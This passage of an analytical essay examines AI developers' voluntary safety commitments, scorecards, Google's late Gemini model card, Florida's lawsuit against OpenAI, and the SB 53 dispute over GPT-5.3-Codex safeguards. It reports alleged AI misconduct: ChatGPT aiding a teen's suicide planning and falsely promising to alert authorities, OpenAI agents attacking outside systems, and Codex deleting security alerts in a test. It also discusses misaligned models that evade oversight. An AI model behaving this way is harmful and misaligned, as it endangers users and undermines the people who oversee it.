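| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Cohere 43, Adobe 37, Stability AI 37, Palantir 37 or 47, Scale AI 37 or 40 |
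| July 2024 | Apple 13 |

Wang and colleagues give two different figures each for Palantir and Scale AI in different parts of the paper. The uncertainty about Palantir also affects the average for protecting model weights, the weakest area. That average is 17 per cent using the zero given for Palantir in the text, or 23 per cent using the full marks given in a table. Both are well below the next lowest average, 34 per cent for encouraging outsiders to report flaws.

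A company could score badly without breaking its word, because only one of the eight promises, to report on models, required it to publish anything. This matters most for weight security, where a detailed public account of the defences might help a thief. The 17 per cent may reflect secrecy more than carelessness. That figure would be weak evidence in the kind of FTC case that Kelley Drye imagined, because the agency would have to show what the company did, not merely that it had published no proof.

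The scoring was also sometimes generous. Companies averaged 92 per cent on identifying AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that make no such models received the points automatically. Meta earned a point on child protection for working with two child-safety organisations, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also cannot show whether a pledge changed what a company did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success and require companies to report on their progress.

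### Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report

Google scored 86 per cent for public reporting in the study. On 25 March 2025, less than three months after the period the study covered, the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, the document in which it normally describes a model's safety tests. Google told Fortune on 2 April that the report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow when the model was ready for full launch. But Google had already made the model available to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

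Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, set out the case against Google on 9 April, citing the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and a voluntary code that the G7 countries had agreed in 2023. They considered the model "almost certainly" covered by the White House promise to publish reports. That promise applies to models more powerful than any rival's, and Google could hardly deny that it covered this one after advertising that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

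Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and suggested that Google either had not finished its tests or was holding back the results. Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate" and that it would publish a fuller report once for each family of models (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). On 28 April, Google expanded the card to 17 pages, reporting "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking and mentioning "third-party external testers" without naming them. It published a longer report in late June.

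### The parliamentarians' letter

Volunteers from the British branch of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, took up the complaint. They emailed their members of parliament asking them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. Sixty politicians had signed when the group published it on 29 August, and the online version of PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and Des Browne, a former defence secretary. The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They wanted it to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the outside testers of each model and the dates of their work.

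PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper for the letter, argued that Google had broken the spirit of paragraph I of the Seoul text and explicitly violated paragraph VIII. Under paragraph I, a company must assess a model's risks before deploying it and should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google said it had tested the model before release, and "as appropriate" let it decide whether outsiders should too. Neither the Seoul nor the White House text set a date for publishing the results, so the delay went against what most readers would expect but was not clearly a breach.

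The complaint under paragraph VIII was stronger. Reporters had asked Google whether the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google had not answered. That is hard to reconcile with a promise to explain how governments take part, "if at all". But Google could have argued that the paragraph calls for a general account of its procedures rather than a list of testers for each model, so PauseAI's word "explicitly" goes too far.

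Google said it was honouring its public commitments, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). It said that "as part of our development process" its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent safety checks by the institute and other outside testers. It also named three private testers to TIME, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but admitted that it had given the institute access only after the public release. This admission was probably more damaging than anything in the letter, because anyone who read only the first statement could easily have assumed that the government had checked the model before its release.

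### What Google changed afterwards

Google met some of the letter's demands. In November 2025, the month it released Gemini 3 Pro, it published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), with results for each category of severe risk. The sections on outside testing describe what "third party evaluator(s)" found on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but do not name the evaluators. In December, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) named the same three private testers as before and announced a wider research agreement with the institute, but gave no dates for the testing.

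According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Anthropic gave the UK institute an early version of one of its models on 22 September 2025, and Apollo Research also tested a version before release. Google keeps more discretion for itself in the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, where it undertakes to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate".

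The company released its next major model more cautiously. On 30 September 2026, it offered Gemini 4 Argon first to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October and has separate sections on independent testing. The letter may have contributed to these changes, but the law had also changed. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new model and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

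### xAI's late framework

The Seoul commitments set one clear deadline, the French summit in February 2025. By then xAI had published only a draft framework, which applied to future models, and it promised a revised version within three months. In May, the Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed its own three-month deadline. The company published a final version in August, about six months after the summit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now includes it among the twelve frameworks compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

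xAI could say that a draft was enough, since the signatories at Seoul had promised to publish a framework and not a final one. But it had no such answer for the three-month target, which it had chosen itself. This was a simpler failure to prove than Google's because a critic needed only a calendar. xAI was also slow to report on individual models. When the letter to Hassabis appeared, it had yet to release a safety report for Grok 4, a model it had launched in July, according to TIME.

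PauseAI UK nevertheless wrote to Google. Joseph Miller, the group's director, said it was also concerned about other apparent violations but chose Google because DeepMind is based in London. The choice made sense for a group trying to interest British politicians, who have more influence over a company with a large British workforce. As a result, Google faced the most organised criticism even though its record was not the worst.

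### Does keeping score punish the companies that sign?

One objection to scorekeeping is that it spares companies that made no pledges. In the White House study, Apple scored 13 per cent, but xAI has no score because it never signed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments.

The objection is less persuasive about how much signing harms a company. OpenAI and Anthropic signed and received scores they could advertise, because the study gave companies credit for publishing evidence. Google received bad press and an awkward letter, but it paid no fine and there is no sign that it lost customers. Scorekeepers can also rate companies that made no promises. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on 100 indicators, both use criteria that do not depend on what a company has signed.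 They can show that a developer is secretive or careless, but not that it broke its word, which is the accusation that attracted the parliamentarians.

Miller concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that Britain needed regulation. A law such as California's SB 53 also applies to large developers that would never sign a pledge. It is unclear how much campaigners and legislators still rely on the White House and Seoul texts in 2026, but they now have stronger texts to cite. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards it had promised, it invoked SB 53. Hassabis has also called for compulsory checks. In July 2026 he proposed an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global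 AI watchdog* (2026).

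## Florida and the families of ChatGPT users: safety claims in deception and negligence suits

Campaigners could embarrass Google over a late safety report but could not fine it, whereas state attorneys general can ask courts for penalties and injunctions when a company misleads consumers. On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, largely over the company's public statements about ChatGPT's safety. Bereaved families have also sued OpenAI. They rely less on its advertising than on the rules it wrote for its models and staff, which they use as evidence of negligence.

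### What Florida quotes against OpenAI

Florida's case opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls page, "Built with safety in mind", and the reply "Not so", according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Four are brought under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the others include negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. The Act's test for deception is nearly the same as the FTC's. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if OpenAI should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

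The table sets OpenAI's main claims beside the facts that Florida alleges against them.

| What OpenAI told the public | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|
| Its parental controls are "Built with safety in mind" | Parents get alerts only if they have linked their account to the child's, and then only in "limited situations". They cannot ask to see what the child told ChatGPT. |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | The free version has no age verification. Researchers posing as teenagers obtained plans for drug use and self-injury. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. |
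| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI promised a safety team 20 per cent of its computing power, gave it 1 to 2 per cent, and then dissolved it. It tested the model GPT-4o for one week instead of months. |
| People can use ChatGPT to help manage their healthcare | In one study, people using AI got a wrong diagnosis as often as people diagnosing themselves. A Texas teenager died after ChatGPT told him that he could safely mix kratom, a herbal supplement, with Xanax. |
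| ChatGPT is a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" and can help run a farm or a family business | AI chatbots made errors in about 45 per cent of answers about world events. Courts fined lawyers who filed cases that ChatGPT had invented. |

Some of the alleged facts predate the claims they are meant to disprove. Florida itself says OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Adam Raine had died in April, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group whose researchers posed as teenagers, published its results in August. Both are evidence of how ChatGPT behaved before the controls existed. Gaps in the controls themselves, such as the need to link accounts, would be better evidence that the parental controls page misled anyone.

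The claim about teenagers is the most useful to the state because it is short, specific and addressed to parents. In response, OpenAI can point to its June statement that it uses a tool to predict users' ages and gives a more protective version of ChatGPT to anyone whose age is uncertain. That does not flatly contradict Florida, since predicting a user's age is not the same as verifying it, so the dispute will probably depend on what a parent would take "safe by default" to mean. OpenAI could say that the phrase describes the product's settings, while Florida will say that parents understood it as an assurance about the product.

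"Core to our mission" is close to puffery, and Florida tries to make it testable by adding figures on computing power. The figures come from a *New Yorker* article of April 2026, not from OpenAI's records. Florida also misdates and overstates the promise, describing it as a 2022 commitment of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. A small share in the first year would not necessarily have broken that promise, but OpenAI dissolved the team after less than a year, which makes the promise hard to defend. A court might still doubt that any consumer chose ChatGPT because of how OpenAI allocated its computing power.

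Florida relies directly on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in one argument. It alleges that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch up to the day before a Google release, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to test the model. Florida argues that the framework required extensive evaluation by experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems. OpenAI may reply that this requirement did not apply because it had rated GPT-4o's overall risk as medium. Florida's better evidence is an admission by OpenAI's preparedness team that the testing had been "squeezed" and was "not the best way to do it".

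Florida's most disturbing allegation has little to do with deception. The state alleges that ChatGPT explained to Phoenix Ikner how to operate a handgun minutes before he killed two people at Florida State University in 2025. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading his chat logs, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. But Ikner was not deceived about ChatGPT's safety, and his victims did not rely on OpenAI's advertising, so the shooting fits the negligence and nuisance counts much better. The fraud count has a similar gap, because Florida states that consumers relied on OpenAI's assurances about teenagers but does not identify anyone who read them.

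### How Florida uses the Model Spec to reach the Foundation

The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. It is a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco, and a Florida court can hear a claim against it only if it has enough connection with Florida. Owning a company that does business there is not normally enough.

Florida therefore argues that the Foundation helps determine how ChatGPT works. According to the complaint, the Foundation sets the group's safety mission and publishes the "Model Specifications", the policies that govern how OpenAI develops and deploys its products, "including ChatGPT in Florida". For this argument, the state needs to show only that the Foundation issued the rules and that they shaped a product Floridians used, not that OpenAI broke any of them.

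OpenAI could answer that the Foundation published the document for the whole world, not for Florida in particular, and that the business trains and sells the models. But the agreements that California and Delaware obtained in 2025 help Florida, because they let a committee of the nonprofit's board stop a model's release. The Foundation can less easily describe itself as a distant owner after promising two states that it will supervise safety. There is no reported ruling on this point.

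### OpenAI's defences and the rulings so far

The only significant ruling so far concerns which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, as WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reported in July. Florida had cited the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that requires parents' consent before a company collects data from children under 13, but only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under Florida law. The state had expressly disclaimed any federal claim.

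In September the federal court sent the case back to Florida's courts without deciding whether OpenAI had deceived anyone. It held that a state consumer claim does not become federal just because it is based on a breach of federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). It also rejected complete preemption, the argument that a federal law has displaced state law so fully that the claim counts as federal.

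In October, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of the private suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it is not liable when criminals misuse factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It has also invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A victim's widow replied that the amendment cannot shield OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

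These arguments would be much less useful against Florida's deception count. Whether ChatGPT is a product matters for strict liability, which can make a manufacturer liable for a defect even if it was not careless, but Florida's consumer statute also covers services. The First Amendment may protect some of ChatGPT's answers, but it does not protect misleading advertising.

OpenAI would do better to answer the deception count by arguing that it disclosed ChatGPT's limits. Florida complains that OpenAI's advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but OpenAI can point to a notice in ChatGPT that says so. It can also cite a passage that Florida quotes from the company's 2023 report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that the model might give "advice on committing crimes" when users made unsafe requests. Florida uses the passage to prove that OpenAI knew of the danger, but it also weakens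 the state's claim that OpenAI took "no effort" to make the public aware of it. Much depends on who was likely to see the warning, since a parent deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT would probably never open a technical report.

### The request for an injunction

Once the case was back in state court, Uthmeier moved for a temporary injunction on 28 September. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy. It would also bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT.

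The motion relies on OpenAI's own calls for restraint. Florida argues that the defendants have publicly endorsed such an order and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Uthmeier challenged Altman to join the request if he "meant what he said about slowing down". Walker and Lotz (2026) noted in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that OpenAI had recently announced it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

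Florida's argument is clever, but a company can support a slowdown without consenting to an order that binds it and leaves its rivals free. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Florida also cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into or attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those incidents may justify concern about new models, but they are little help in deciding whether OpenAI misled parents about a chatbot. If the court finds that OpenAI's advertising was deceptive, the obvious remedy is to make the company change it.

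As of early December 2026 there is no report of a ruling on the motion.

### Raine and the changes to the Model Spec

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. According to Florida's account of their complaint, ChatGPT helped their son plan his death, advised him on hiding an injury from his family, and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led someone to intervene. Their claims include negligence and defective design.

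In an amended complaint that October, the family added an argument about changes to OpenAI's rules. In 2022 the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that encouraged self-harm. In May 2024, days before it released GPT-4o, OpenAI published a Model Spec under which the model was to keep talking to users who were thinking of suicide, let them feel heard, and encourage them to seek help. OpenAI changed the rules again in February 2025, and the family alleges that it removed suicide and self-harm from the list of content the model had to refuse.

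OpenAI had already adopted a stricter rule, which helps the family because it suggests that a stricter design was possible. The later changes suggest that the company considered the subject and made a choice, which is worse for a defendant than an oversight. The family also says that OpenAI weakened the rules to keep people using the product.

However, the change has an innocent explanation. A flat refusal can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, and OpenAI's new rule still required the model to offer crisis resources. Much of what ChatGPT allegedly told Adam broke both the old rule and the new one. The family can therefore argue either that the new rule was careless or that OpenAI failed to make its model follow it. The first argument requires the family to show that the old rule would have prevented the harm, which is difficult if the model did not reliably follow its rules.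 The second argument does not depend on the change in wording.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer of November 2025. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone from evading its safeguards. The family's lawyer objected that OpenAI was blaming a child for using the product the way it was designed to work. The terms of use are a weak defence against the charge that OpenAI designed the model carelessly, because the company knew teenagers used it.

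### Tumbler Ridge and the rule on calling the police

In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, two at the family home and six at a secondary school, before dying by suicide. Florida's complaint gives the number killed as nine, which is correct only if it includes the attacker. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence. The company considered telling the police but decided not to because it did not see a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone.

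Families have sued in British Columbia and California, alleging that employees who reviewed the account wanted to alert the Canadian police and that OpenAI's leaders overruled them. A company ordinarily has no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but OpenAI's practice of reviewing dangerous accounts gives the families grounds to argue that it should be treated differently. OpenAI had a team looking for threats and a rule for when to report them, and it had this user's conversations to review.

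OpenAI described the rule publicly in August 2025, in a post titled *Helping people when they need it most*. It wrote that if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, "we may refer it to law enforcement". The word "may" means that OpenAI did not promise to make a referral. The post also appeared two months after OpenAI had banned the account, so nobody could have relied on it when the company made its decision.

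OpenAI says it applied its threshold for reporting accounts. The families can reply that the threshold was too high, since a company that waits for an imminent plan will miss dangerous people who are vague about their plans. After the shooting, OpenAI loosened the criteria and said it would have reported the account under the new ones.

American courts usually do not let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to a safety measure that the defendant took after the injury. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence forbids it, and California has a similar rule. Plaintiffs may use the later measure for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. Lawmakers adopted such rules so that companies would not leave a hazard in place for fear that fixing it would be used against them. Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury, so it does not exclude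 the changes OpenAI made to the Model Spec before Adam Raine died.

### Why breaking an internal rule is not automatically negligence

Plaintiffs often treat a company's breach of its own rule as proof of negligence. Courts generally let jurors see the rule but do not let it set the legal standard. A leading example is *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright*, which the Indiana Supreme Court decided in 2002. Ruth Ann Wright had slipped on a puddle in a Wal-Mart garden department. The trial judge told jurors that Wal-Mart's employee manuals tended to show the degree of care the company recognised as ordinary, and the jury found for Wright.

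The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that the legal standard is what a reasonably careful person would have done, and that a company's opinion of ordinary care does not change that standard. A shop might tell staff to clear every spill within a minute to impress customers, or to be more careful than the law requires. An employee who took two minutes would have broken the shop's rule without necessarily being careless.

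The court also reasoned, as a matter of policy, that companies should be able to adopt the best practices they can think of without making each one a legal obligation. Otherwise, the company with the most demanding manual would be the easiest to sue, and its lawyers would advise it to shorten the manual. Jurors may still consider the manual, because it is evidence that the precautions it prescribed for staff were practical and that the company had thought about the risk.

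Florida's Supreme Court took a similar view in *Pollock v. Florida Department of Highway Patrol* (2004), a case about the patrol's response to a stalled truck. It held that a written policy can help a jury decide whether a defendant performed an existing duty carefully, but cannot create the duty. This holding could matter to Uthmeier's negligence count, in which he alleges that OpenAI's duties "were assumed voluntarily" as a condition of selling ChatGPT in Florida. He doesn't connect this allegation to any particular promise.

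The principle also limits a company's defense that it obeyed its own rules. If OpenAI's threshold for calling the police was unreasonable, the company would not be excused because its staff followed it. This is more useful to the Tumbler Ridge families than proof of a breach, because OpenAI says there was no breach.

Wal-Mart wrote its manual for employees, whereas OpenAI publishes the Model Spec for everyone. This difference is important because *Wright* protects a company from having its rule treated as the standard of care in a negligence case, but not from a deception claim if it tells consumers it follows a rule when it does not.

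### When a voluntary step creates a duty

OpenAI's review of dangerous accounts might also count as an undertaking. Many American courts follow section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. The section applies when someone carelessly performs a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect third parties. They are liable if their carelessness increased the risk of harm, if they had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the victim, or if the harm occurred because someone relied on the service.

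The Tumbler Ridge families would have some difficulty meeting these conditions. OpenAI's review did not obviously make the attack more likely than if the company had never looked at the account. The victims did not know about the review, so they could not have relied on it. The families might argue that the ban increased the danger by alerting the attacker and leaving OpenAI unable to monitor the account, but they would need evidence that this affected what happened.

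Another death that Florida cites fits the theory more closely. Joshua Enneking's family alleges that ChatGPT told him it would pass his suicidal thoughts to the authorities if he gave specific, imminent plans, and that it never did. If that is accurate, the model offered a protective service directly to the person at risk, and he may have disclosed his plans because he expected somebody to come. ChatGPT would also have described a practice OpenAI did not have, because the company wrote in its August 2025 post that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI would probably argue that a chatbot's answer cannot commit the company to anything. But it designed ChatGPT to answer such users, and it could hardly expect a person in crisis to check the answer against company policy.

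A court that accepted the undertaking theory would have to limit it carefully, because if screening conversations for threats made a developer liable for every threat it missed, the developer could best avoid liability by not screening. The requirement of increased risk or reliance reduces this problem, since imperfect screening alone does not make a developer liable.

### OpenAI rewrites the Model Spec

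On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including harm minimisation, honesty and human agency. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explained that more capable models need judgment for situations their instructions do not cover. It dropped much of the detailed style guidance but kept firm limits on what the models may do.

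The rewrite came about two weeks after a group of other states sued OpenAI over the safety of its chatbot. Despite the timing, there is no direct evidence that lawyers influenced it, and OpenAI's stated reason is plausible. Developers have an engineering reason to prefer principles to long lists of rules, because no list can anticipate everything users will ask.

Whatever the motive, the change makes a violation harder for later plaintiffs to prove, because it is easier to show that a model broke a specific instruction than that it gave too little weight to minimising harm. But a general value applies to far more conversations than a narrow rule, so a plaintiff will nearly always find something to quote. The rewrite helps OpenAI little in the existing cases. Adam Raine's family can still rely on the 2024 and 2025 versions, which were in force when he was using ChatGPT.

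### The verdict against Meta

New Mexico has already taken a case of this kind to a jury. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023, alleging that the company had misled the public about how safe Facebook and Instagram were for children. Investigators posing as minors had set up accounts and recorded the sexual material and approaches they received. In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. Meta said it would appeal.

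Meta's defence resembled the one open to OpenAI. Meta said it worked hard to protect users and had been clear about the difficulty of finding and removing dangerous people and content. The jury was not persuaded, which suggests that admitting imperfection in general terms may not be enough when a company also reassures parents. New Mexico had Meta's internal documents, which let jurors compare what Meta's staff knew with what the company told the public. Florida based its complaint mostly on press reports, court testimony in Elon Musk's case and OpenAI's publications. It will need similar internal documents from OpenAI to make the same comparison.

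Florida's penalties could quickly become large. At the maximum of $10,000 per violation, 37,500 violations would reach the sum New Mexico won against Meta, and Florida says that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. The amount would depend on whether the court counted each advertisement, each person who saw it or each child who used ChatGPT. The New Mexico verdict does not bind a Florida court, and social networks differ from chatbots in important ways. One difference may hurt OpenAI, because ChatGPT generates its own answers, while Meta could attribute much of the danger to other users of its platforms.

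### The FTC's proposal on steering

The FTC's July 2026 proposal on ideological slant would apply deception law to AI systems that steer users without telling them, but the agency would often have to infer the promise it wanted to enforce. ICLE objects that developers warn users to expect errors. Those warnings also complicate Florida's claims about reliability, but they don't help OpenAI defend the statement "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which the company wrote and addressed to parents.

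The objection is weaker for steering than for ordinary mistakes, because OpenAI has published something close to a promise not to steer users. In its 2025 versions of the Model Spec, it instructed the model never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Warning users that ChatGPT makes mistakes does not tell them that someone has deliberately slanted its answers. The FTC would still have to persuade a court that consumers understood an instruction to a model as a claim about the product, and few consumers have read the Model Spec. The agency would have even less evidence of a claim if a developer published no such document.

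## The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint: a voluntary framework becomes law

To win its deception count, Florida has to show that OpenAI's claims were likely to mislead consumers. To penalise a large developer under SB 53, California only has to show that the developer departed from its own safety framework. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Less than six weeks later, the Midas Project, the watchdog that had criticised xAI for missing its own deadline, accused OpenAI of violating the law.

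### What SB 53 requires

The central provision, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

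A framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds to the danger, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover risks from the developer's own internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight. But the law doesn't set a danger threshold or prescribe safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government the power to check them.

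A developer may change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, their results, and the other steps it took to comply.

The law separately forbids "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. It also forbids large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The exemption covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misread its own framework might escape liability for announcing that it had complied and still be liable for failing to comply.

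A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The exception should reduce that worry, since it protects honest and reasonable warnings that turn out to be wrong. A cautious lawyer might still advise silence, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable.

Only the attorney general can sue, so the Midas Project could complain but not take OpenAI to court. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. Even several maximum fines would mean little to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A ruling that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more, because any other claimant could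 quote the ruling.

### The disputed clause

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long tasks with little supervision. Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

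A table in the framework lists the risk and corresponding safeguards for each danger threshold. One safeguard for High cybersecurity reads, "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment [...] for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, perhaps by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research. The neighbouring column describes the risk that a model could bypass OpenAI's own controls and so weaken its defences against every other danger. That description begins, "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack.

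The Midas Project read the safeguard requirement as written. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity, which triggered the requirement, but did not appear to have put the safeguards in place, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI replied that it needs these safeguards only when a model combines High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy.

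In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was "ambiguous". It acknowledged that readers could take the clause to require the safeguards regardless of autonomy, and promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

The layout of the table gives OpenAI's reading some support. The safeguards appear under the heading "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each one corresponds to a risk in the next column. The only risk in that column that involves a misaligned model is the one that depends on autonomy.

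I find the Midas Project's reading more natural, though not by much.

OpenAI's line begins with "Require" and has one condition, large-scale internal deployment. If OpenAI had wanted autonomy to be a second condition, it could have added it there. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gave the same reading in April 2025, long before the dispute. Its summary lists safeguards against misalignment among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, although it adds the word "probably".

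Another table in the framework commits OpenAI to requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High "in any of the Tracked Categories", which include biology. Taken literally, that would have applied to the models OpenAI had been treating as High in biology since 2025. But the line appears in the entry for long-range autonomy, under the heading "Potential response", so OpenAI can argue that it, too, applies only to autonomous models.

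Nathan Calvin of Encode, the campaign group OpenAI had subpoenaed in the Musk case, denied that the wording was ambiguous. He suggested that OpenAI was blaming the wording rather than admitting that it had not followed its plan. A court's decision would be hard to predict. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project, but they are reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule. No court has yet interpreted a rule that a company wrote for itself and a statute then made binding.

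OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the clause before the release, which SB 53 allowed as long as the company published the new text with a justification. Instead, it left the old wording in place and explained in a different document what it had meant. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

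### Whether the model was autonomous

The complaint depends almost entirely on the autonomy condition, because OpenAI nearly conceded the rest. It wrote in the system card that it had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, and that this did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report". OpenAI could also argue that the model was never truly High, since it had applied the rating as a precaution and lacked definitive evidence. Altman's announcement that the model "hits 'high'" would weaken that argument.

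OpenAI told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", based on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. It used substitutes because, as it acknowledged in the system card, it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the capability was absent, and that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

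The test results are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80 per cent of OpenAI's simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise the model set off alarms, found a key in a log file, and used it to delete the alerts. A US government testing body also saw it produce new findings after tens of hours of work. But it failed some of the exercises in evading defences, and it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security company.

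OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, its own reading of the clause would have required the safeguards. But the attorney general would have to prove the breach in court, so the lack of a good test for autonomy might help OpenAI.

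### What the attorneys general did

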